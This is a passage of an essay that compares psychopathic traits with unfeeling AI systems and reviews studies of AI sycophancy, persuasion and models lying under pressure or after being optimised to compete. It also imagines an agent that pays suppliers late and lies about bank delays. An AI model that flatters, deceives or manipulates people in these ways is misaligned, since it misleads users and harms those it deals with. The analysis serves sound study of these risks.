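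A goal could push an unfeeling AI to harm people. In Fortune's climate example, the AI hates no one, but people are in the way of lower emissions. Steven Byrnes also tries to identify such a push when he argues that some kinds of AI would be "ruthless sociopaths". But these arguments are about what the system aims at and how much it can do. In them, the missing feelings explain only why nothing holds the system back, which leaves open whether a rule, a competing goal or a human supervisor could do so instead.

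### Three test cases

Unfeeling machines differ so much in other ways that it helps to keep three in mind.

- **A chess engine.** It picks strong moves. It has no language, knows nothing about people and has no aims beyond the game.
- **An affectless assistant trained on human text.** It has learned from countless apologies, love letters and frauds, and can write more of them on request. It answers what people ask and has no project of its own.
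- **An affectless agent that pursues one goal for months.** It makes plans, keeps track of money and other resources, and deals with people who may help or obstruct it.

All three are without feelings by supposition. Whether any real system has feelings is a separate question.

An example that Nerantzi takes from Russell and Norvig shows how easily different kinds of AI can be confused. In it, an agent whose goal is to win at chess blackmails its opponent. An ordinary chess engine could not do this, because it has no concept of a secret and no way to send a threat. The blackmailer needs an assistant's knowledge of people and an agent's freedom to act outside the game. Without these, its lack of guilt would make no difference to what it did.

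The alarming argument would seem absurd to anyone who considered only the chess engine, because it has no feelings and nobody is afraid of it. The argument seems obviously right for the months-long agent, but there it is hard to tell whether the danger comes from the missing feelings or from the agent's persistence and power to act. The assistant can be charming and can feign sympathy. This could come from the human-written text it learned from just as well as from its lack of feelings, though it is easy to assume the lack of feelings is the cause.

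Comparing the chess engine, the assistant and the agent helps to separate the possible sources of a trait. A trait that follows only from having no feelings should be present in the chess engine. If it first appears in the assistant, human text probably has something to do with it, and if it appears only in the agent, the long pursuit of a goal is the likelier source. The method is rough, since the three also differ in general ability and in how much they can affect. Some items on the checklist also hardly apply to the engine. It has no remorse, but raters judge lack of remorse by how someone reacts after doing wrong, and the engine has never done wrong.

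## Lack of guilt, shallow emotion and callousness

Every comparison between AI and psychopaths draws on the affective facet of the PCL-R, which consists of lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, callousness or lack of empathy, and failure to accept responsibility. Raters cannot observe feelings, so they infer them from what a person says in an interview and what the files record about his behaviour. Each item therefore combines an inner state with conduct. An AI without feelings would share the inner state by definition, but it would not necessarily behave the same way.

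### What a rater looks for

To score lack of remorse or guilt, a rater considers how a person talks about those he has hurt and what he did afterwards. Some prisoners say they regret only their prison sentence. Others express remorse, and the rater has to decide whether to believe them. Novelli's *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* repeats some of Hare's examples. A young man who had committed a murder said, "Yeah, sure, I feel remorse", but admitted under questioning that he didn't "feel bad inside about it". Another inmate thought his murder victim had benefited from the crime by learning "a hard lesson about life". The item concerns an inner state, but much of the evidence for it comes from conduct, such as whether the person made amends or did the same thing again.

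Of the four traits, shallow affect is the most purely about what a person feels. The rater looks for coldness, a narrow range of emotion, and dramatic displays that end too soon to be convincing. One of Hare's inmates said he really cared for his overworked mother and meant to make her life easier. When the interviewer brought up the money he had stolen from her, he said he still had some of it hidden and looked forward to a party. A rater could count this towards shallow affect or callousness, since the items overlap.

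Callousness is a disregard for other people's feelings, rights and welfare, and it concerns how someone behaves as much as what they feel. Raters look for contempt towards victims and a history of decisions that ignored other people's suffering. A rater would have little reason to give a high score to a man who felt nothing for anyone but had always treated people considerately.

Failure to accept responsibility is mostly conduct, usually speech. The person denies what he did, blames the victim or the police, or plays down the damage. This item is the least obviously connected with a lack of guilt, because someone who feels no guilt has no painful feeling to escape and could calmly admit what he did. He may still make excuses to avoid punishment or to protect a high opinion of himself. *Conscience and its interrelated constituent aspects*, a study of 123 offenders and 158 other people, found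 that distorted thinking about one's own conduct did not predict lower guilt or shame. If that is right, excuses are a poor sign that guilt is missing.

### Psychopaths have feelings

Psychopaths get angry, bored and excited. A very high score on the PCL-R even requires some feeling, because the lifestyle facet includes proneness to boredom and the antisocial facet includes poor control of behaviour, which often means a bad temper. A being with no feelings could not be bored, so it would score lower on that item than many psychopaths.

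Some feelings may even be stronger in the most callous offenders. Researchers coded the descriptions of crimes in the court verdicts on 109 male German prisoners. Men with higher Factor 1 scores showed more positive, energised emotion during their crimes, as opposed to negative emotion (rank correlation 0.32). Factor 2 scores showed no such relation, but correlated weakly with impulsive reactions (0.14). Verdicts are second-hand evidence of what offenders felt, but the result suggests that the men with the least guilt often enjoyed their crimes.

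Many psychopaths feel less fear and pain than other people, but they still feel some. Novelli notes that they react much less to the threat of an electric shock, yet still dislike shocks and try to avoid injury.

Physical measurements of emotion are less consistent. Burley and colleagues review several studies that looked for weak emotion using skin conductance, which rises slightly when a person sweats. In one, male inmates with high Factor 1 scores differed less than others in how they responded to emotional and neutral sounds. In another, psychopathic offenders responded less to everything, emotional or not. A third, with people outside prison, found no relation.

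Burley and colleagues then measured the pupils of their 102 volunteers, since pupils widen with emotional arousal. The volunteers looked at scenes, photographs and videos of faces, and listened to sounds. Their pupils were larger for unpleasant material than for neutral material, but the size of this effect was unrelated to boldness, meanness or disinhibition. The result is limited because few people on a university panel would come near the cutoff for psychopathy. Pleasant material also did not widen pupils more than neutral material did, so the test provides little evidence about pleasure.

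Some of what raters record as shallow affect may also be difficulty describing emotion. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* identifies alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, as a mediator. A person with alexithymia may seem in an interview to feel less than he does.

Nerantzi describes emotions as having several components. Someone who meets a bear, for example, judges it dangerous, has a faster heartbeat, feels something unpleasant, shows it in their face, tends to flee and attends to nothing else. Psychologists treat all of these as components of fear. In a psychopath, several may be weak while the judgment of danger is accurate. An AI without feelings would lack the unpleasant feeling, but it could still classify the bear as dangerous, give the danger priority and move away. The two therefore differ in which components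 of an emotion they have, as well as in how much they feel.

### Why a conscious AI could be callous too

Even if the trouble with AI is that it feels nothing, a conscious AI would not necessarily be safer, because consciousness does not guarantee moral emotions. Psychopaths, who were also the counterexample to Graziano's essay, are conscious, yet many of them feel little or no guilt about hurting people.

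A defender of consciousness might argue that it may guarantee at least some moral emotion, since psychopaths' moral emotions are weak rather than absent, but guilt too faint to affect what someone does would not protect anybody. A better argument is that psychopaths are rare, at perhaps 1 to 4 per cent of the general population, so consciousness normally comes with a conscience. That is true of humans, who also share an evolved social nature and years of dependence on other people. A conscious AI might share neither, in which case the human percentages would not show how likely it was to have a conscience.

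The counterexample shows only that consciousness is not enough for guilt. It leaves open whether guilt is possible without consciousness, and it gives no reason to expect that a conscious AI would be callous. A conscious AI's character would depend on which feelings it had. It might feel compassion, or it might enjoy solving problems and be indifferent to people. It could also feel resentment or a dread of being switched off, which an AI without feelings could not, and these could give it a reason to do harm.

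### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Some philosophers hold that people without moral emotions cannot properly understand morality either. Their main evidence comes from a test that the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that a researcher describes a misdeed and asks whether it is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it or if it happened elsewhere, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it, because it hurts, but that talking without raising a hand would be fine if the rules changed.

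The finding that psychopaths tend not to draw this distinction goes back to Blair (1995), who gave a version of the test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths tended to say that breaches of convention would be wrong whatever the authorities allowed. The philosopher Neil Levy concluded that for psychopaths hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking, but Blair's psychopaths mostly made the opposite error. Prisoners may answer this way to seem strict and reformed, in which case they could know the difference and conceal it.

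Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to sort misdeeds into the two categories and told them that exactly half belonged in each, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the misdeeds. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

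*Psychopaths and blame* defends a version of the older view. Telling the men that half the items belonged in each category made the task easier, and intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in their answers, so clever men may have worked out the pattern from how other people talk. The affective facet predicted worse performance, although the total score did not. One would expect this if weak feeling interferes with moral judgment, but it is a single finding about part of the scale, and other research suggests the opposite. When 100 male offenders ranked crimes by how much punishment each deserved, those with higher Factor 1 scores did better and those with higher Factor 2 scores did worse, and the two effects cancelled out in the total.

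The test may also partly measure how serious people think a misdeed is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional misdeeds once the researchers had matched the two for seriousness. If the test does partly measure seriousness, Blair's result would be weak evidence about moral concepts even if larger studies replicated it.

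Studies using other methods have found narrower differences than a general ignorance of right and wrong. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how much they supported five kinds of moral concern. The more psychopathic offenders gave weaker support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to the other concerns, which included loyalty to one's group and respect for authority. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that people with high psychopathy scores condemned physical injury as much as others did but saw much less wrong in frightening someone. They judged a threat to be about as acceptable as an act that neither harmed nor frightened anyone. They seem to have missed one reason not to do something, which is that fear is bad for the person who feels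 it.

A person can also know what society forbids and privately disagree. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some American online workers judged whether an action was acceptable to them, and others judged whether society would find it acceptable. The results suggested that people high in psychopathic traits differ from other people in both judgments. A 2013 review of the Turiel test and five other methods, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment are subtle, and much smaller than their behaviour would suggest. Later evidence gives little reason to disagree.

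Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have found this gap between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour puzzling. It is a particular problem for moral internalists, philosophers who think that sincerely judging an act wrong gives a person some motive to avoid it. Many internalists used Blair's findings to argue that psychopaths repeat moral words without making real moral judgments. This defence is much weaker if psychopaths understand morality nearly as well as others do. In that case, a person can know that an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it, and there is no reason to expect moral knowledge to motivate a machine either. An AI without feelings could answer moral questions correctly and still not use those answers when choosing what to do, unless its makers had designed it to.

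### How feeling is supposed to teach people not to harm

In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, Blair explains the disorder in terms of learning. He proposes that a child who hits another child finds the victim's distress unpleasant to see and, after enough such experiences, finds the thought of hitting unpleasant too. A child who is hardly bothered by others' distress doesn't learn this aversion, whatever rules the parents teach.

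Comparisons with autism lend the theory some support, because autistic children usually pass Turiel's test. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, boys with autism and two other groups of boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had trouble sharing other people's distress, while the autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking. So either ability can be impaired without the other, and trouble reading minds doesn't by itself make a person callous.

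The theory is about how humans acquire an aversion to harming others, and it does not show that every learner needs feelings to acquire one. A program can learn from a lowered score without feeling anything, so an engineer could train one to avoid injuring people, but the score would have to cover the right injuries. A child who responds to distress does not need a list of injuries, because a crying face affects the child even when no parent anticipated the cause. This may be an advantage of feeling over rules, but it is limited because people feel little for victims they never see.

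### Noticing what other people feel

Most tests find that psychopaths can work out what other people are thinking, yet they behave as if they never considered it. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) looked for the reason in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*. They had 106 prisoners count dots in a picture that also showed a human figure. What the figure could see distracted men with high psychopathy scores less than it distracted the others, which suggests that psychopaths can take another person's perspective but do so less when nothing prompts them.

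*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, suggests that outside the laboratory, a man who considers his victim's view only when it helps him could avoid registering the fear and pain he causes. The experiment on psychopaths was far removed from such a situation. It measured small differences in response time, and *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* reports a dispute over whether the task measures mind-reading. The figure in the task faces one way and may simply draw attention in that direction, as an arrow would. If so, the psychopaths were better at ignoring a distraction. Even if the task does measure mind-reading, the result could reflect a lack of motivation, since people who get nothing out of thinking about others may never form the habit.

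Tests of how well psychopaths read emotions have mixed results, so the common claim that they read others perfectly and merely fail to care is too simple. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, inmates tried to tell from photographs of eyes what people were feeling. Their performance had almost no relation to Factor 1 (a correlation of 0.02) or to the affective facet (−0.01). *Understanding empathy deficits* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, slightly larger in affective empathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* adds that psychopaths sometimes give the same answers as other people while their brain activity differs.

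Questionnaires separate the two kinds of empathy more clearly. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* compared PCL-R scores with how much concern the men said they felt for people in trouble and how often they said they took another person's perspective. With the other kind of empathy held constant, higher scores on Factor 1, which includes coldness, were associated only with less concern, and higher scores on Factor 2, which includes impulsivity, were associated only with less perspective-taking.

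The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen rejects most of this. He argues that researchers have refuted almost every claim about psychopathy or failed to support it (Cooperman, 2026, *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*). In his view, people with the diagnosis perform just like others in empathy experiments, and measurements of skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity do not show the shallow emotions that theory predicts. The eye test results and Burley and colleagues' pupil measurements fit his argument well. The meta-analyses and the results from the 800 prisoners do not, though questionnaires are weaker evidence than they look. A man who tells a rater that he does not care about his victims will probably say the same on a questionnaire, so agreement between the rating and the questionnaire may only show that he answers consistently.

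Larsen is probably right that there is little support for the popular picture of psychopaths as people who feel nothing, but they probably do differ emotionally from other people to some degree. If they didn't, the comparison with AI would be much weaker. Cooperman points out that the people we call evil would then know what their victims feel and could control themselves, but would choose not to. Something other than missing emotion would have to explain their crimes, and we couldn't tell from an AI's lack of emotion whether it shared that cause.

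### A missing capacity and an impaired one

Aristotle remarked that we call an animal blind only if it would naturally have sight, and for the same reason nobody calls a stone blind. A psychopath lacks guilt in roughly the way a person with very poor eyesight lacks sight, because guilt is part of normal human development and in him it has developed badly. A chess engine would not naturally have guilt at all, so its lack of guilt is like a stone's lack of sight.

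Nerantzi accepts that the causes differ but holds that psychopaths and AIs both lack moral emotions. This may be enough for her argument about blame, since if someone has to feel guilt to be responsible, it hardly matters why he can't. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting behaviour, because what psychologists know about missing guilt comes from people whose guilt is impaired but who have much else intact, including motives such as anger and boredom that an AI without feelings would lack.

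Even if people with less guilt do more harm, it doesn't follow that a being with no guilt would do the most. A chess engine has no guilt and harms nobody. The human trend would extend to such beings if guilt were the only thing that varied. For some purposes, it may be reasonable to treat guilt that way among prisoners, who all have bodies, appetites and enemies, but a chess engine has none of these.

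People with an impaired ability also still have some of it. The prisoners in Drayton and colleagues' study took the figure's perspective when the task required it. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* found that psychopathic prisoners' brains responded normally when they imagined themselves in pain, but abnormally when they imagined someone else in pain. A therapist could try to build on that response to their own pain. An affectless AI would have no weak feeling to strengthen, so anyone who wanted it to behave considerately would have to rely on its goals, rules and training.

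### The affective items applied to the three test cases

The table shows what a rater who knew nothing about the machines' inner states might record.

| Item | Chess engine | Affectless assistant | Affectless agent with one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of remorse or guilt | nothing to rate, as it has wronged nobody | apologises readily, but may repeat the mistake | depends on whether harm to people counts in its plans |
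| Shallow affect | shows no emotion | can write warmly and at length about emotion | may show little, or whatever helps the goal |
| Callousness or lack of empathy | has no dealings with people | usually attentive to what users say | likely if people's welfare has no weight in its goal |
| Failure to accept responsibility | gives no account of itself | tends to accept blame too easily | may report its errors or hide them |

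The chess engine has no remorse, but it does not "lack remorse" in the checklist's sense, because it has done nothing wrong to feel remorse about. Hare's rules allow raters to omit an item when they lack the information to score it. Omitting it would be correct here, because a score of 2 would imply that the engine was indifferent to wrongs it had done, and a 0 would imply that it had a conscience.

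The assistant is harder to rate, because it produces so much of the evidence that raters use. Novelli argued that psychopaths misuse moral language because they do not feel what the words mean, and that a machine's competent use of such words would be some evidence that it had feelings. His example of an incompetent machine was a chatbot that answered questions about morality with remarks about God and policemen. This test was probably too easy. Language models now discuss remorse fluently, so anyone who accepts the test has to take seriously the possibility that they feel something, but a system that learned from millions of human apologies can use the word "sorry" correctly whether or not it has feelings. We have supposed that the affectless assistant has none.

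To judge an assistant's remorse, a rater would have to look at what it did after apologising. Making the same mistake the next day would look like false remorse, but the assistant could simply have retained nothing from the earlier conversation. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, explain that a conversation normally leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the next one starts from the same state unless a separate system has stored something. A person with severe amnesia could also apologise sincerely and then repeat the offence.

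Unlike a psychopath, the assistant may be too ready to accept responsibility. Fabes and colleagues cite research on five widely used assistants that tended to agree with what users seemed to believe, because the people who rated their answers during training had often preferred agreement to accuracy. An assistant like this may admit to an error it never made, so its admissions of guilt would be no more reliable than a psychopath's excuses.

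Callousness is a serious possibility only for the agent that runs for months. Suppose its goal is to keep a factory's costs down, and it discovers that paying small suppliers late saves money. If neither its goal nor its rules cover the suppliers' welfare, it will pay late and keep doing so even if one of them goes bankrupt. A rater who saw only the records would call this callous. But an agent with feelings about everything except suppliers would produce the same records, while an unfeeling agent with a firm rule to pay on time would produce quite different ones. Whether such an agent would also actively exploit people is a question about meanness.

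## Charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation

The four interpersonal items are superficial charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, and conning or manipulation. They describe things a psychopath does, often with some skill, whereas the affective items mostly describe what he lacks. Lacking feelings wouldn't by itself give an AI these skills, so if it shared these traits, they would have to come from another source.

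### What each item requires

Charm requires fluent speech and a good sense of what a listener enjoys hearing. It is superficial when the speaker's interest in the listener is not real. An AI without feelings would not necessarily be charming, but if it were, its charm could only be superficial.

Grandiosity is an inflated opinion of oneself. It requires an idea of oneself and one's rank among others, and usually a wish that others accept the ranking. Pride and the wish to be admired are feelings, so an AI without feelings has less reason to be grandiose than a psychopath does. It could still overestimate its abilities by mistake rather than out of vanity, as a faulty forecasting program might overestimate the chance of rain.

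Lying requires believing one thing and stating another so that somebody will accept it, so a system that gets a date wrong by mistake has not lied. The checklist item concerns habitual lying. Cleckley's patients lied even when they gained nothing by it, so some may have enjoyed it or done it without thinking. Manipulation requires the most of the four traits, because a manipulator must have an aim, work out what another person hopes for or fears, and use that to get his way, usually at the other person's expense.

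Most people feel guilty about cheating a friend, and someone who doesn't has one less reason to be honest. But people also often lie because they are ashamed, afraid of punishment or fond of somebody. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) point out in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that people regularly tell white lies and soften hard truths to protect a relationship. An AI without feelings would lack these motives as well as the guilt, so we can't tell from its lack of feeling whether it would lie more or less than a person.

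Even in people, coldness and charm are only loosely related. Among the Swedish prisoners, the interpersonal and affective facets had a correlation of 0.43, so differences in one accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in the other.

### Imitating empathy and exploiting people

Many people find it disturbing that AI can read and imitate emotions it does not have. Some researchers have aimed for this combination. Nerantzi quotes Ortony and colleagues, who want a computer model that can predict and explain human emotions, but who see no point in a model that has emotions itself.

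Comparing AI to psychopaths combines two claims, that AI imitates empathy and that someone uses the imitation to exploit people. Either can be true without the other. A tired nurse who tells her thirtieth patient of the day "that must be frightening" may feel nothing at that moment, but she isn't exploiting the patient. A jealous husband may have affective empathy, vividly feeling his wife's dread of being alone, and still manipulate her by using that dread to keep her at home.

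The Göttingen philosopher partly accepts this distinction, writing that psychopaths, unlike AI, choose their own purposes. But in *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, published in The Conversation, she also argues that a machine designed to look as if it had feelings is always manipulative, even in a care home. People respond to signs of emotion through perceptual processes they do not control, even when they know that the machine feels nothing. She adds that handing a lonely or sick person over to such a machine treats them as an object, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anyone is really listening.

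The argument about respect is serious, but it is mainly a criticism of whoever replaces the carers. The argument about manipulation seems too broad. Actors make audiences cry over people who do not exist, through processes the audience does not control, but people don't call this manipulation because the audience knows about the pretence and wants it. Whether a pretence is manipulative depends on whether the listener knows about it and who benefits from it.

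*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) defends imitated empathy for what it does for the person who receives it, and leaves open whether AI can have empathy. In one study it cites, health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on a public forum with answers from verified doctors, and preferred ChatGPT's for both quality and bedside manner. Other research suggests that people tell virtual agents things they would hide from a person, because they worry less about being judged, and that they feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. In informal tests, Inzlicht and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed concern without signs of fatigue and did not favour one ethnic group over another.

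The evidence for benefit is weaker than this may suggest. The health professionals were third parties, and Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the patients might have felt differently. They also warn that a system offering unconditional sympathy could encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner, and that people could be led to put the interests of the system's makers before their own. *Apathetic Conversations* (2022) is more critical, objecting that developers use empathetic replies to keep users engaged, that such replies prompt people to treat the system as human, and that the result tends towards a shallow happiness whose only aim is to have no negative emotions.

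Inzlicht and colleagues report that ChatGPT, while sympathising with them, told them it could not share feelings as humans do. This disclosure distinguishes it from a psychopathic swindler, whose imitation of sympathy would usually fail if he admitted the same to his victim.

### How models persuade

A manipulator has to be good at persuasion, though persuasion is not the same as manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The human experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash prizes.

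In the first two experiments, a conversation with an AI moved people's attitudes an average of 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. Every group of humans was less persuasive than the AI. Nineteen canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, did 5.9 points worse than the AI in the third experiment. The debaters did 6.0 points worse, and still 4.1 points worse after using a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said.

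Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to human length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

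The slowed AI was no better than the coached debaters. Slowing it did not change how much feeling it had, so a lack of feeling can't explain the unrestricted AI's advantage. A likelier explanation is the amount of information it gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and a correlation does not prove that the claims persuaded people, but Hackenburg and colleagues also tested some rival explanations. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so sounding certain does not explain its success either.

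This looks more like an overwhelming lecture than charm, but it has something in common with glibness. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation (0.05) to people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what donations achieve, yet people also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. So a system that may have no feelings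 seemed warmer in writing than human canvassers did, though they may have been at a disadvantage without their voices and faces.

Successful persuasion is not in itself a con. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes, while the AI had no stake in the result and pursued the aim the researchers had set. Both effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

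### Flattery

The closest thing to superficial charm in current assistants is sycophancy, excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 widely used models 11,587 statements about people's conduct and requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than humans did.

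Two thousand of the items came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had voted that all of these writers were. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases. The contrast with the human figure of 0 per cent is somewhat artificial, because the researchers picked only posts with that verdict, but 51 per cent is still high. The Decoder repeats an example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

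Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got the flattering model ended up about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering models more. In another experiment, the effect was the same whether people believed that an AI or a human had written the reply. Telling users that a reply comes from an AI, as Inzlicht and colleagues ask, may therefore be fair to them but not protect them from the effect. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a possible reason for the effect, which is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person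 in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view.

A psychopath flatters because he wants something, whereas the assistant's flattery seems to come from training. After a model has learned to write from human text, developers have it produce many replies, score each one and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. People tend to reward agreement, and the company believes that adding these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model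 was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence than OpenAI's after-the-fact interpretation of its own mistake, because the experiment compares versions of the same model. The researchers had the AI's side of 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the result. The warm models answered questions on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so the training had not simply made them less capable.

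Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates were between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than those of the original models. Nature published a version of the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

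The models trained to sound caring were less truthful than the cold ones, which is evidence against the idea that coldness makes a system dishonest. This does not show that real compassion would make an AI less truthful, since the experiment changed only how the models wrote. But some earlier writers on psychopathic robots recommended giving machines a more emotional manner, and the result counts against that remedy. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of a reply separately from its content and found that flattery was no more harmful in a friendly tone than in a neutral one. Both results can hold, because a warm tone may do little damage by itself, while training a model to be warm can change what it tells people.

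Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that the type of input, the perspective it is written from and how certain the user claims to be all affect how sycophantic the reply is. A swindler also adapts to his listener, but he does so to get something from them. When an AI does it, the main beneficiary may be the company, because people return to a system that agrees with them.

### Lying and deceptive selling

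To show that a model lied, researchers need evidence of what it believed as well as evidence that its statement was false. *The MASK Benchmark* is designed to provide both. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it contains more than 1,500 examples. In most, researchers ask a model neutral questions to establish what it takes to be true, then pressure it to state the opposite. In some examples, private instructions give the model the facts but encourage it to tell the user a false story. In others, the test is whether it will repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims.

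*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that most models lie when pressed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate about the facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but not more honest. Knowing more facts evidently does not make a model more honest, just as knowing right from wrong does not make psychopaths behave better.

These lies still differ from the pathological lying on Hare's checklist, which is unprompted and often has no purpose. The models in the test mostly lied because their instructions or the situation pushed them to, much as an employee might repeat a company's false story. That may be a serious fault, but it is closer to obedience than to a liking for deceit.

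Competition can also create this pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media posters, and optimised them for success.

| Aim | Improvement | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 per cent | 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9 per cent gain in vote share | 22.3 per cent more disinformation; 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric |
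| Social media engagement | 7.5 per cent | 188.6 per cent more disinformation; 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so real customers might reward deception less, and a rise of 188.6 per cent could start from a low level. But deception rose in all three settings. The optimisation changed and the models' emotional life, if any, presumably did not, so the increase must come from the optimisation.

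A defender of the psychopath comparison could reply that a lack of guilt can be necessary for the exaggeration even if it never changes. Perhaps a model with a conscience would have refused to exaggerate, whatever it was rewarded for. This is the most plausible role for missing guilt in any of these studies, but it is a limited one. Human salespeople on commission have consciences and sometimes exaggerate anyway, so guilt is not a reliable restraint. An engineer could also try to provide another restraint by penalizing false claims more than sales are rewarded.

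### Which of the three machines could have these traits

A chess engine has no feelings, yet it has no charm or grandiosity and doesn't lie or manipulate. A typical engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so even when players say it has set a trap, its choice of move doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. When it displays a large advantage for its own side, it isn't boasting, because it would display the same advantage for its opponent if the two sides were swapped.

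An assistant without feelings has plenty of charm, which it learned from human writing and from users who rewarded agreement. A rater who saw only its conversations could reasonably give it the maximum score for glibness. Grandiosity is harder to find. The assistant may inflate users' opinions of themselves by praising all their plans, but it usually backs down as soon as they disagree with it, which a grandiose person would be unlikely to do. It may lie under pressure. It has no goals of its own that would lead it to con anyone, but the company that runs it or a fraudster who uses it can easily supply them.

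Manipulation is most likely in the agent that pursues one goal for months, because it deals with people who can help or obstruct that goal. Suppose a supplier calls the agent that pays a factory's suppliers late. If the agent has learned from human correspondence and gives honesty no weight, it may apologise warmly and say that the bank has delayed the payment. That reply would combine superficial charm, a lie and a small con. The agent would have little use for grandiosity, though, since overrating its own abilities would make its plans worse. It would also lie only when lying served its goal. If suppliers could check its claims against the bank's records and took their business elsewhere when it deceived them, an agent that planned well would tell them the truth. Cleckley's patients, by contrast, went on lying when they had nothing to gain.

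## Meanness, or exploiting others rather than merely not caring

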